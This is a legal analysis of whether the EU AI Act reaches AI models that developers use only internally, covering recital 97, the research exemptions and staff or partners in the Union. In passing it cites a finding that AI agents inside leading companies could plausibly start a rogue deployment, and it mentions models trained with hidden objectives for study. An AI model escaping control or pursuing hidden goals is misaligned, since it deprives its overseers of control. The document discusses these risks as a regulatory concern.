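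Step 4 is the weak point because it depends on a recital. It also takes little account of the exclusion in sentence 12, which Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The exclusion would make this step fail for an ordinary model that helps staff write reports, but the step can still hold for a systemic-risk model if sentence 13 is an exception to the exclusion. The argument is therefore much stronger for the invented developer's model than for internal models in general.

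Pistillo also argues that the opposite view would produce a strange law. The Act covers internal AI systems, so if it left out internal general-purpose models and the systems built on them, it would regulate tools built on weaker, narrower models while ignoring the most capable ones. This overstates the gap somewhat, because a company can have duties for a system even if it has none for the model inside. An internal hiring tool, for example, would have to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems whichever model it ran on. But the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include AI research, the use that worries Pistillo most, so a system that designs its own successor could fall outside both sets of duties.

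He admits that lawmakers may have intended some difference in treatment. He cites Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who wrote the chapter on Article 2 in another commentary on the Act and describe the model duties as arguably a "light" version of the duties for systems.

### A broader meaning of "placing"

Pistillo makes a separate argument that doesn't depend on an AI system. Article 3(10) requires "supply" for use on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity. He reads "supply" as making something available, and a commercial activity as any activity in a business context. On this reading, a company that makes a model available to its own staff for business purposes would have placed it on the market.

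In support, Pistillo cites the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation, whose definition of a commercial activity includes use "in the business of the operator or trader itself". He also points out that the Commission's internal-process example fits this meaning well. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, summarised an earlier version of his argument in *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). That summary applies the broad meaning of "placing" only to systems, and Pistillo's May 2026 chapter extends it to models.

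He has doubts about the argument himself. Most people wouldn't describe giving a tool to one's own employees as placing it on the market. The broad meaning would also make placing a system on the market almost the same as putting it into service, except that placing would require a business context. He also notes that the drafters wrote "use in the Union" in the definition of putting into service but "use on the Union market" in the definition of making available, which suggests that they meant different things. He calls the argument from integration more persuasive.

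The deforestation regulation may even hurt his argument that internal use counts as placing a model on the market. EU lawmakers evidently can cover a company's own use expressly when they want to, but they didn't in Article 3(10) of the AI Act. Article 3(11) gives him some support. It defines putting into service as the "supply" of a system to a deployer "or for own use", so under the Act a company can supply a system to itself. The counterargument is that Article 3(10) lacks Article 3(11)'s express mention of own use.

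### The case that internal use alone never counts

The restrictive view starts from the articles. Article 2(1)(a) uses "putting into service" only for systems, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes marked, shows the same contrast in Articles 1(2) and 3(3). Article 1(2) describes rules for placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Article 3(3) defines a provider as someone who places a model or system on the market "or puts the AI system into service".

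Lawmakers amended the Act a year after the Commission published its internal-process example, without changing any of this wording on models. That slightly favours the restrictive view, but the amendments mainly aimed to simplify the Act. Lawmakers may also have kept the wording because they agreed with the Commission's interpretation.

The drafting isn't perfectly consistent. Article 2(1)(a) doesn't mention putting models into service, but Article 2(6), one of the research exemptions, covers "AI systems or AI models" developed and put into service purely for scientific research. The drafters evidently thought a model could be put into service, and the exemption would do little for such models if internal use could never bring them under the Act. Pistillo speculates that lawmakers saw no need to mention putting models into service in Article 2(1)(a). Recital 97 would explain why, since it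 already treats a model inside an internal system as placed on the market.

The main legal objection is that the recital may not have that much legal effect. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989), the Court of Justice held that a recital can help interpret a legal rule but cannot itself be a legal rule. In *Nilsson* (1998), it held that a recital cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a recital cannot justify interpreting those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording.

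Pistillo cites all three cases. He uses *Casa Fleischhandels* to support relying on recital 97, and the other two against recital 109, which seems to offer researchers a wider exemption than Article 2(6) does. A critic can reply that if a recital cannot widen an exemption, it cannot widen the Act's scope either. Pistillo could answer that recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. That answer works only if the definition in Article 3 can be read that way.

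Sentence 12 is also a difficulty for the restrictive view, because if internal use never counts as placement, the exclusion serves only to reassure. It is a difficulty for the opposite view too, because the articles contain no corresponding exclusion. If the definition of placement covered a company's own use, every firm that used its own general-purpose model to write memos would have placed it on the market, and only a recital would protect the firm from the duties. A court would then have to let the recital narrow the articles as well as explain them.

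Some of the provider duties are also a poor fit for a model with no outside users. Article 53 requires the provider to give information to companies that build on the model, but no outside company builds on an unreleased model. It also requires a public summary of the training content, which would be odd for a secret model. The duties in Article 55 to assess risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft make sense with or without customers. The phrase "relevant obligations" in sentence 13 might let a court apply only the duties that fit, but Article 53 itself doesn't provide for this.

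The Cambridge Commentary doesn't settle the matter. Pistillo cites its chapter on Article 2 for similar points on both sides, including the contrast between models and systems and the gap a strict reading would leave. The Institute for Law & AI, which runs the project with the University of Cambridge, says the commentary aims to set out the strongest arguments on each side without pressing one preferred reading throughout.

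### The invented developer under each view

The invented developer finished pre-training on 30 July 2026. Suppose its staff start using the model in the Union on 1 September, through a coding assistant, to write software for a successor model. The company has no product and no customers. The table shows whether this use, or either of two variations on it, places the model on the market.

| View | Staff use a coding assistant built on the model | Staff use a tool built on the model to rank job applicants | Staff run the bare model, with no system around it |
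|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's internal-process example | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| Commission's earlier questions and answers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pistillo's argument from integration | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pistillo's broad meaning of "placing" | Yes | Yes | Yes, if for business purposes |
| Restrictive view | No | No | No |

Under the Commission's internal-process example, the coding assistant probably doesn't count as placed on the market, because the developer provides nothing to third parties. The Commission refers to processes essential for "providing" a product or service, and a company that hasn't finished its product isn't providing one. The Commission might respond that the assistant is essential to a future product, a natural argument against a company like Safe Superintelligence, whose whole plan is to build one product. But if "providing" included every product a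 company hopes to sell one day, most commercial research would qualify.

The answer could change when the successor goes on sale. Suppose the company launches the successor in Germany and keeps the old model to check the successor's answers for dangerous content. The old model may then be essential to a service for third parties. If so, the company would have placed it on the market without changing it or showing it to anyone.

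Under the Commission's example, a systemic-risk model that ranks ten applicants for an office job would come under the full set of model duties because the ranking affects the applicants' rights, yet the same model could help design a more powerful successor without triggering any of those duties. This is close to backwards if the duties are meant to control large-scale risks. The Commission's earlier rule avoids the problem by covering both uses.

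If the coding assistant counted as placing the model on the market, the developer's deadlines would also come earlier. As a US company, it would need to appoint a representative in the Union before 1 September 2026. Its technical documents and the public summary of its training content would be due on that date. The Commission already had its enforcement powers by then, so it could act if the developer failed to comply.

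Other duties would start even earlier. When the developer settled its training plan on 2 March, it presumably already intended to let its own staff use the model. If internal use is placement, the developer was already planning to place the model on the market, so it would have had to notify the European Commission by 16 March and manage risks from the start of training on 1 April. The Commission's earlier questions and answers tie the duties that start during development to models "intended for" the market. But almost every developer intends to use its own model, so if internal use through a system is enough, this condition excludes hardly anyone except companies that keep their models out of the Union.

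Counting internal use as placement would also affect companies that release their models later. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its public launch. If a company did the same in the Union today, the duties that start at placement would apply about six months before launch.

### What the Court of Justice would have to decide

A case would most likely reach the EU courts because a company challenged a Commission decision, such as a fine. The judges would have to start with Article 3(10) and ask whether a company can "supply" a model on the Union market by giving it to its own staff. If the wording rules that out, recital 97 cannot change the result under *Deutsches Milch-Kontor*, and the judges would have to adopt the restrictive view. If the wording allows that reading, the recital becomes strong evidence that lawmakers meant to include at least some internal use.

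The court would then have to decide how far to follow the recital. For the invented developer, the outcome would depend mostly on whether sentence 13 removes the exclusion for harmless internal processes. If it does, the coding assistant is enough for the model to count as placed on the market. If it doesn't, the judges would have to decide what makes a process essential to a product, and whether a product that doesn't exist yet can count. They might also have to decide when an internal tool is in service, which is easy for an assistant that the whole staff uses every day but much harder for a script that one researcher runs to try out the model.

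EU courts also consider a law's purpose, and both sides could rely on Article 1. It lists a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the Act's aims, which favours covering a dangerous model wherever its developer keeps it. The developer could respond that Article 1 also aims to improve the internal market, and describes the rules for general-purpose models as rules for placing them on the market. In a case about a fine, the developer could add that penalties need a clear legal basis, and that one inferred by combining three sentences of a recital is not clear enough.

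The restrictive view is stronger on the articles alone, especially for a company with no product. The opposite view is still plausible, because recital 97 is hard to explain if lawmakers meant to exclude every internal use, and judges worried about powerful unreleased models would find enough support in the text to adopt it. The Commission's own example is perhaps the hardest to defend legally, because it needs a generous reading of Article 3(10) to count some internal use as placement, yet doesn't mention sentence 13 of the recital, which deals with the most dangerous models.

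## Exemptions for research, testing and development

If a court held that internal use can count as placing a model on the market, the developer could still argue that its work is research. The AI Act has three provisions on research, and even the European Commission does not always distinguish them. In its one sentence on the subject, the Commission's *Scope and objectives* page places research, development and prototyping outside the law "before an AI system or model is released on the market". That sentence mixes the wording of two provisions and omits the third. It also mentions only release, although one provision can stop applying when a company starts using a system internally.

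*Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption and Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption. The remaining provision is an exclusion at the end of Article 3(63), which defines a general-purpose AI model.

| Provision | What it exempts | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(8), development-phase exemption | Research, testing and development work on a system or model, except testing in real-world conditions | Until placement or putting into service | The first placement or use in service, including in-house use of a system |
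| Article 3(63), exclusion from the definition | Models in use for research, development or prototyping | Until placement | Placement on the market |
| Article 2(6), scientific-use exemption | Systems and models that someone developed and put into service only for scientific research and development | No time limit | Any other purpose |

### Work on a model before it goes into service

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development, whatever their goal. Recital 25, in the AI Act Explorer's copy, expressly extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research. A company building a chatbot to sell in Germany is therefore as exempt during development as a university studying proteins. Both still have to comply with other EU law.

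The exemption can end before the first sale. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, point out that putting a system into service includes in-house use at a research institution. Pistillo sees no conflict between Article 2(8) and his view that the Act can cover internal use, because he reads the exemption as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external.

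It is less clear how much of that period the exemption covers. Developers usually plan and experiment, then pre-train a base model, then improve it with further training. Apollo Research's 2025 summary of Pistillo's argument puts all of these stages inside the exemption, but in his 2026 chapter Pistillo allows that Article 2(8) may cover only some of them. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law-firm report on a separate set of Commission guidelines, equates the exempt period with "the training stage".

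If the exemption in Article 2(8) covers all of training, it is hard to reconcile with the duties that seem to start before release. Limiting those duties to companies that plan a European release doesn't remove the conflict, because the exemption applies regardless of a company's plans.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Under Article 3(57), this means temporarily testing a system for its intended purpose "outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". Meszaros and colleagues imagine a diagnostic system that records consultations in a hospital room and sends them to the developer's laboratory, without showing the doctors anything. They think this may already be real-world testing, because the developer is trying out the system for its intended purpose. If the developer were only checking the hardware or the data connection, the work might still count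 as development.

This distinction works badly for AI companies, because a coding assistant may be intended for use in the laboratory itself. Engineers who try it on the company's live code are in a laboratory in the ordinary sense, but they are also testing it under highly realistic conditions. Meszaros and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define "real-world conditions". Its definition of testing in such conditions also mentions only systems, so it offers little guidance on experiments with a model that isn't part of a system.

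### The exclusion from the definition of a general-purpose AI model

The exclusion in Article 3(63) may be the most powerful of the three for a developer that does not release its models. In AGORA's copy of the original 2024 law, the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Only a general-purpose AI model can be a systemic-risk model, so a model cannot be one while the exclusion applies, even if its training took 3 × 10^26 operations. The company would not have to notify the Commission about the model, and the Commission could not designate it as a systemic-risk model.

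Read literally, the exclusion could last forever for a company that never places its model on the market, because all of its research takes place "before" a placement that never comes. On this point, the literal reading seems better than one in which "before" assumes a later release. Under that alternative, research on a model that never reached the market would face stricter rules than research on one headed for release, which would be strange in a law about market access.

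The words "used for" in Article 3(63) are harder to interpret. Article 2(8) concerns research "regarding" a model, meaning the model is what is being studied or developed. The exclusion in Article 3(63) could also cover a model that serves as a tool in someone's research. In ordinary English, a model that writes training code for its successor is "used for" development. The article does not limit the exclusion to development of the model itself, though it could be read that narrowly.

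Recital 97 is stricter than Article 3(63), because it excludes only models used "for the sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. Under that wording, a company would lose the exclusion if it also used its model to sort job applications. Wernick and Meding read the recital as a separate exemption for systemic-risk models and ask how prototyping could be the sole purpose of such a model. But the recital's sentence refers to the definition of general-purpose models as a whole, so it probably just explains Article 3(63).

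The exclusion also ends when the model is placed on the market, so the dispute about internal use matters here too. If building a model into a staff tool and putting the tool into service counts as placing the model, the exclusion would end on the tool's first day. The developer could reply that recital 97's rule on integration applies only to general-purpose AI models, and that a model used for development isn't one. Both rules keep some effect under either argument. The exclusion still protects experiments on models that haven't been built into a tool if the integration rule takes priority, and the integration rule still covers internal tools for hiring or customer service if the exclusion does. The text doesn't settle which takes priority.

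### Systems and models made only for science

Article 2(6) can exempt a system or model even after it goes into service, but only if both its development and its use are solely for scientific research and development. According to Meszaros and colleagues, a university that builds an image-analysis system for research and uses it only for research is exempt. The exemption does not cover a university that buys a commercial cancer-screening tool, even if it uses the tool only for research, because the company that built it had another purpose.

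They find the law unclear when developers change a system's purpose during development. In their example, a hospital team starts building a tool to detect skin cancer in patients, then decides partway through to finish it purely for research. An AI company could face the same problem if it trained a model for sale, decided the model was too dangerous to release, and gave it to a team that studies deception in AI. The model may then be used only for scientific research, although the company developed it to sell.

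Recital 25 is stricter than recital 109. Under recital 25, AI systems outside the research exemption "should remain subject" to the Act even when people use them for research. Recital 109 says that people who "develop or use" models for scientific research need not comply with the duties of general-purpose model providers. The "or" suggests that scientific use alone might be enough, which would help the team studying deception. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital can't override an article, and Article 2(6) requires both development and use for science.

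Wernick and Meding question whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8), which refer to "AI models" without specifying which kind, cover general-purpose models. They think the rest of the Act points to separate exemptions for those models. Their doubt is reasonable given how loosely the Act uses its terms, but "AI models" would normally include general-purpose ones.

A company may build a special-purpose scientific system around a general-purpose model. Pistillo suggests that the system might be exempt even if the model isn't, because Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models". If so, the developer could still owe duties for the model. Pistillo notes that the Cambridge Commentary's chapter on Article 2 takes a different view.

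The research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market, so Wernick and Meding argue that it may not protect researchers who upload a model alongside a paper. Meszaros and colleagues assume that it also covers placing a model on the market solely for research. The wording supports Wernick and Meding, although a researcher could still argue that an occasional free upload isn't a commercial activity.

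### Is a company's research scientific?

The exemptions depend on what a company does with each model, so calling it a research laboratory doesn't exempt it. Being a business doesn't disqualify it either. According to Wernick and Meding, commentators accept that the work of a corporate unit such as Google Health could, under certain circumstances, count as scientific research. For Meszaros and colleagues, the test is whether an organisation carries out the activity exclusively for science. Public institutions can often show this more easily because they tend to be more transparent, but whether an organisation is public or private is at most a clue.

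The Act doesn't define scientific research, and EU law has no common definition of it. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, a page from January 2026, stakeholders had asked the Commission to clarify in more detail how the research exemptions work in practice. The Act's main clue to what counts as scientific research is recital 25, which deals with product-oriented research separately. Pistillo concludes that research aimed at a product can't qualify under Article 2(6), though Article 2(8) still protects it before deployment.

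To find the boundary, he turns to REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH also separates scientific research from product research, and it exempts scientific research from some of its duties and restrictions. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or research "under controlled conditions" with less than one tonne of a substance per year. Product research means scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The European Chemicals Agency's guidance gives laboratory-scale analysis as an example of scientific research and scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as an example of product research.

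Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose, and gives examples of AI research that might pass or fail them.

- Scientific: "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it safely.
- Scientific: interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model computes its answers. OpenAI, for instance, trained small models similar to the outdated GPT-2 with most of their internal weights forced to zero, which made the computations easier to untangle.
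- Scientific: a model from Google DeepMind and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies.
- Product-oriented: training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current AI systems.
- Product-oriented: ways to get more work out of the processors that train models.

The comparison gives courts a concrete reference point, but the AI Act has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit. The systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations would be the obvious substitute, but lawmakers didn't mention it in the research exemptions.

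Scientific research can also be very large. Pistillo himself raises the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. The ATLAS collaboration's paper announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had around 3,000 authors, and nobody would call that work product development. It is hard to see why AI research on that scale couldn't also be science.

That objection is strong against a size limit but weaker against the requirement of controlled conditions. Under the chemicals guidance, conditions are controlled when there are procedures to minimise or control people's exposure to the substance and the risks from it. The collider is huge but tightly controlled, whereas an AI agent that can edit its developer's code and use its computers may not be tightly controlled, even if only a few people work with it. METR's finding that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly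 have started a small rogue deployment suggests that controls on internal AI are still imperfect. Control therefore seems a better test than size, although neither appears in Article 2(6).

Purpose is the more natural test given the wording of recital 25, but it can be hard to apply. Pistillo imagines an AI system that invents and tests a new machine learning method, which the system's developer later adopts for its next generation of models. The work might have looked like basic science at the time and like product development a year later.

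### The broader idea of research in data protection law

Pistillo cites Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* among works that draw parallels between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Under Recital 159 of the GDPR, scientific research should be given a "broad" interpretation. The examples listed there include applied research, privately funded research, and "technological development and demonstration". The recital doesn't mention the scale of the research.

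This idea of research would help AI companies a great deal. A privately funded project to develop a better training method easily fits the GDPR's examples, but under Pistillo's reading of the AI Act it would probably count as product-oriented.

There are good reasons not to carry the GDPR's definition of scientific research over to the AI Act. The AI Act deals with product-oriented research separately, and a definition that included all technological development would largely erase that distinction. The GDPR also relaxes some of its rules for research but continues to apply, whereas Article 2(6) removes a model from the AI Act completely, so a court could reasonably want a narrower definition. Pistillo notes that the Cambridge Commentary is more critical of the comparison, and Meszaros and colleagues point out that the GDPR itself defines scientific research only loosely.

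### A model used only for interpretability experiments

Suppose the invented developer's staff in the Union use its model only for interpretability experiments. They feed it test questions, record what happens inside the network and try to identify which parts produce which answers. Nobody uses the answers for any other work.

The developer has a good case for exemption under Article 2(8), because its staff are researching the model itself before it is placed on the market or put into service. Article 3(63) should also help, since the model is used only for research.

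The company would need Article 2(6) only if its experimental software counted as an AI system in service. That exemption would be harder to obtain. A small model trained specifically for an experiment, like the ones OpenAI built, would easily qualify. A company that uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model probably wants it for more than research, so a regulator would doubt that the company developed it solely for science. The company's training plans and investor presentations would be relevant evidence.

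The experiments could also become product-oriented. Pistillo's examples suggest that this would happen if the staff began using their findings to repair weaknesses in a product. There would be no clear moment when the work changed, especially if the same team did both kinds.

### A model that writes code for its successor

Staff in the Union might use the coding assistant from the earlier example every day to write software for the successor model.

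Article 2(8) exempts the development of the successor, which is not yet in service or on the market. The exemption doesn't cover the assistant that does this work if it is already in service, so the assistant can remain subject to the Act. The distinction is deliberate, because recital 25 keeps other AI systems within the Act when people use them for research and development.

The exemption in Article 2(6) almost certainly doesn't apply. The staff are trying to build a more capable model, which falls on the product side of Pistillo's distinction, and they use the assistant daily across the company. The developer could argue that creating a more capable model is itself a scientific experiment, but that argument would be stronger under the GDPR's broad idea of research than under recital 25.

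The developer's best argument is that, read literally, Article 3(63) excludes a model that writes code for its successor, because the model is being used for development. Pistillo argues that the developer has already placed the model on the market by building it into the assistant, which ends the exclusion. A court would have to choose between these views, and concern for safety might lead a judge to prefer Pistillo's, though the developer's reading of the article is simpler.

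### A developer that plans one eventual product

Scientific research can be hard to distinguish from product development at a company like Safe Superintelligence, which plans a single product. If the purpose of an experiment depends on the company's final goal, every experiment there is product-oriented, including work on safety, because the product is supposed to be safe. But if it depends on the immediate aim of each project, much of the work could be scientific, since the company may not know what the product will look like.

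Pistillo seems to lean towards judging purpose by the immediate aim. He classes model organisms and interpretability as science because they are usually "not directly aimed at" making AI more capable or improving products. This is sensible for a team that studies how models work, even at a company with commercial plans, but it is harder to apply to a large training run. A company could accurately describe the run as a test of a scientific idea about learning, while its investors could just as accurately describe it as a step towards the product. Because Article 2(6) requires research to be the "sole" purpose, the run would probably not qualify for the exemption.

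A company's plans for a model can also change after training. Meszaros and colleagues ask whether a model developed purely for research would lose its exemption retroactively if it turned out to be commercially valuable. The Act is unclear on this. They also warn that companies could describe commercial work as research to avoid the early costs of compliance. Most evidence of a company's real intentions would be in its own files.

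The classification matters less while the company only trains and studies its models, because Article 2(8) also exempts product-oriented work. It matters more once staff in the Union use a model in their work, for instance as a coding assistant. A developer planning a single product could reach that point years before it has anything to sell.

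## Staff, offices, partners and computing sites in the Union

The dispute about internal use matters only if that use has some link to Europe. The hypothetical developer began with no European staff, partners or servers. Adding them one at a time shows which links matter under the AI Act and that several seemingly important ones do not.

For models, Article 2 has one territorial test, placement on the Union market. For AI systems it has three, and Osborne Clarke's marked copy of the Act shows that the July 2026 amendments left them unchanged:

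- **Own use in the Union.** Under Article 3(11), a provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its "own use in the Union". Article 2(1)(a) then covers the provider.
- **A deployer in the Union.** Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers that "have their place of establishment or are located within the Union".
- **Output used in the Union.** Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

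None of these rules refers to models, so a European office doesn't by itself bring a company's model under the Act. For example, a lobbying office in Brussels with no access to the model doesn't affect whether the Act covers that model.

### Ten engineers in Paris

Suppose the developer opens an office in Paris and, on 1 September 2026, lets ten engineers there use its internal coding assistant. Their colleagues in California have used it since early August.

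The own-use rule fits these facts best. Pistillo gives almost the same example, a developer that gives staff in its EU offices access to an internal system. He also quotes the Blue Guide, which dates putting into service from the "first use within the Union by the end user" for the intended purpose. The month of use in California therefore doesn't count, and the developer puts the assistant into service when the first engineer in Paris starts using it.

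The Act sets no minimum number of users, so one engineer would be enough. A Californian who opens the assistant in a Paris hotel during a conference is a harder case, and Pistillo notes that it is still unclear how "in the Union" will be interpreted. The best argument for not counting the traveller is probably the reference to "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. A company that restricts the assistant to its American offices, and says so in its internal instructions, doesn't intend anyone to use it in Paris.

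Article 3(4) defines a deployer as someone using a system "under its authority". Pistillo suggests that technical staff located in the Union could themselves be deployers when they use an assistant that their company developed overseas, but engineers at work normally act under their employer's authority, so the company is the more natural deployer. The deployer rule covers the company only if it has its place of establishment in the Union or is located there. A company with a staffed office in Paris probably meets that condition, but one with no European premises and ten employees working from home in the Union might not.

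A French subsidiary would make the case clearer. It is a separate legal person, so it would be a deployer established in the Union, and its American parent would be supplying the system to another company rather than to itself. This might also strengthen the argument that the parent has placed the model on the market, though that is an inference, because the Commission's examples don't cover supply within a corporate group. A developer worried about the model duties might therefore prefer to employ the engineers directly.

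### A team that only receives the output

Now suppose the Paris engineers have no access to the assistant. Staff in California run it and send the engineers the code and research reports it produces. The own-use rule no longer applies, because nobody uses the system in the Union. The deployer rule probably doesn't apply either, but its wording depends on where the deployer is, not where it uses the system, so someone could argue that it covers a company with a Paris office.

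Article 2(1)(c) still applies. Pistillo describes the same sequence, in which a foreign company builds a system outside the EU, uses it there to speed up AI research, and shares the results with staff in the Union, who use them. Recital 12 lists "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions" as outputs, and code is plainly content.

The article covers output that "is used" in the Union, but its recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024) treats this difference as material. It doesn't matter for the Paris team, because the company sends them the code on purpose. But if a Californian wrote a blog post with the assistant and a reader in Lyon followed the post's advice, that might satisfy the article but not the recital.

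Read literally, the output rule could extend much further. Suppose the assistant writes half the code for an app that the company later sells in Germany. The assistant's output then runs on German phones, as the company intended. On this reading, the Act would cover any AI tool that helped to write software for the European market, wherever the tool's users were. A court would probably look for a limit, perhaps by separating the output from a product made with it, but the article doesn't draw that distinction.

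A company covered only by the output rule is more clearly a deployer than a provider. It uses the assistant under its own authority, which is all Article 3(4) requires. To be a provider, it would have to place the assistant on the market or put it into service, and the definitions of both refer to the Union.

### What the rules for AI systems require

The provider or deployer of an AI system may have very little to do under the Act. The European Commission says in its FAQ that systems outside the regulated categories face no requirements. When it prepared the original proposal, it estimated that this would be true of 85% of AI systems.

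The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to make sure, as far as they could, that staff who worked with AI systems understood them well enough. The Commission didn't require outside courses or certificates. The training staff needed depended partly on what they already knew, so engineers who build AI would have needed little. The Commission later proposed replacing this duty with one requiring itself and the member states to encourage training, so its older advice on Article 4 is no longer reliable.

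The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025 to both old and new systems. They ban inferring people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so an assistant that measured engineers' frustration through their webcams would be unlawful. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to AI agents. An ordinary coding assistant is unlikely to breach any of these prohibitions.

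The transparency rules are slightly harder to apply to a company's internal tools. Providers must tell people that they are interacting with an AI system and mark AI-generated content so that it can be detected. Engineers already know that their coding assistant is an AI, but it is less clear whether the company must mark generated code that it uses only internally.

The duties become heavy if the company uses AI for hiring. Annex III of the Act lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, with specific high-risk uses in each. If the developer builds a tool on its model to rank applicants for an eleventh job in Paris, it is both the provider and the deployer of a high-risk system. As the provider, it must:

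- have the system go through a conformity assessment and sign a declaration that it complies;
- apply the CE mark and register the system in an EU database;
- run a quality management system and keep documentation for ten years.

As the deployer, the company must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The coding assistant could also become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate the engineers' performance, another use listed in Annex III.

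These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The July 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 2(11) allows member states and collective agreements to give workers more protection than the Act does when employers use AI. The Paris office could therefore have duties under French law that the Act doesn't impose. EU law also protects its staff if they report wrongdoing.

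### Whether the engineers bring in the model duties

The rules on systems require little for an ordinary coding assistant. The duties on models are much heavier. If the Paris engineers also trigger those duties, the developer would have to assess and reduce the systemic risks of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. Recital 97 might have that effect, because it treats a provider's own model as placed on the market once the provider puts a system containing it into service.

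The developer can meet the condition for that bridge when its engineers use the assistant in Paris, because it has put a system into service for its own use in the Union. It can't meet the condition through a team that only receives code from California. Pistillo concludes that internal use of models inside AI systems could trigger the Act under Article 2(1)(a) to (c). That holds for the duties on systems, but the output rule alone doesn't seem to trigger the model duties, because it can apply to a system that the company never put into service in the Union.

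This is an inference from the definitions, but the European Commission's guidelines support it. The Commission treats a model inside another company's system as placed on the Union market once that company supplies the system in the Union or starts using it there. It doesn't mention systems that only send their output into the Union.

If giving staff in the Union access to a model counts as placing it on the market, access for ten engineers in Paris could bring the model under the Act's risk duties. Those duties apply to the model as a whole, so they would also cover its use by a thousand people in California. The developer could avoid this by never giving the Paris office access. Withdrawing access later would probably be less effective, because a model is placed on the market only once, when it is first made available.

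The company could instead buy its engineers licences for a commercial model. According to the Commission's FAQ, an employer that gives its staff licences for a model already on the Union market is not that model's provider and doesn't have to check its compliance. On this view, the Act might influence where companies let people use their best models more than how they control those models.

In the Commission's internal-process example, the condition about people's rights depends on where the affected people are, not where the staff are. The FAQ's condition about essential processes requires the product or service to be for third parties "on the Union market". Recruiters in California who used the model to rank applicants in Lyon would therefore place it on the market, even if nobody in Europe had access to it. Ten engineers in Paris who only used it to write code probably would not. The FAQ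 also says that internal use counts "at least" in these situations, which leaves the Commission room to add others.

### Giving a partner access

The market test is more directly relevant to partners, because they are outside the company and receive something from it. For each partner, the test depends on whether there is supply, commercial activity and use on the Union market.

Location mattered less in the Commission's first draft. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) gave examples of placement without mentioning the Union. It also treated a developer as a model's provider if the developer gave the model to a partner "on or outside the Union market" and the partner's system then reached the market. In the final guidelines, eight of the nine examples refer to the Union or European market. The other, about internal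 processes, mentions people in the Union but doesn't say where the third parties must be. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final guidelines, therefore slightly overstates the change when it says that every example now refers to the Union or European market.

Under the Act, a developer with a partner in Munich is in a different position from one with a partner in Texas. If the Texan partner might take the model to Europe, however, the developer still needs to clearly exclude the European market.

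### A free pilot at a German hospital

Suppose the developer lets a hospital in Munich use the model free for three months to summarise patient records. This is almost certainly placement on the market, because the hospital is a separate organisation that uses the model in Germany, and free supply counts. A company that runs a pilot to find out what hospitals might pay for is acting in a business context. This would be true even if the hospital were a non-profit, because the relevant commercial activity is the supplier's. The Act also has no general exception for short pilots with few users.

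Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer is the model's provider whether the hospital uses an API or has a copy on its own servers. If the hospital builds its own system on the model, it may become the provider of that system, but the developer remains responsible for the model. The developer would need a representative in the Union, technical documents and a training summary before the hospital's first login.

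The developer could argue that the pilot is only a test. Article 2(8) doesn't support this argument, because its exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which clearly include a working hospital. Article 3(57) is more promising, because a real-world test that meets the Act's detailed conditions doesn't count as placing the system on the market or putting it into service. But the definition refers only to systems, so the model inside the system could still count as placed on the market. A court might find that odd and extend the protection to the model. If the pilot isn't a formal test of this kind, the developer has little to argue.

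### A joint project with a university

If a developer gives researchers at a Belgian university accounts to study how its model answers legal questions, it supplies the model for use in the Union. If its own staff in California instead run the researchers' questions and send back the answers, the university receives output but not the model, so the developer probably isn't supplying the model. But if the developer automated this exchange, it would be hard to distinguish from an API, which the Commission lists as a way to place a model on the market.

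It is harder to tell whether the project is a commercial activity. A single unpaid collaboration that ends in a published paper doesn't look like one under the Blue Guide's factors. The project looks more commercial if the company wants to improve a future product or keeps exclusive rights to the results. A model developed partly for commercial use wouldn't qualify for the scientific-use exemption just because a university studies it.

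The Commission has shown some sympathy for academic models. It raised its rule-of-thumb threshold for general-purpose models from 10^22 operations in the draft to 10^23. In a footnote, it explained that its earlier reference models below the new figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, and were "unrepresentative of models that should be in scope". This helps the university only modestly, because the footnote is about models that non-commercial groups trained for research, and the university would be borrowing a company's model.

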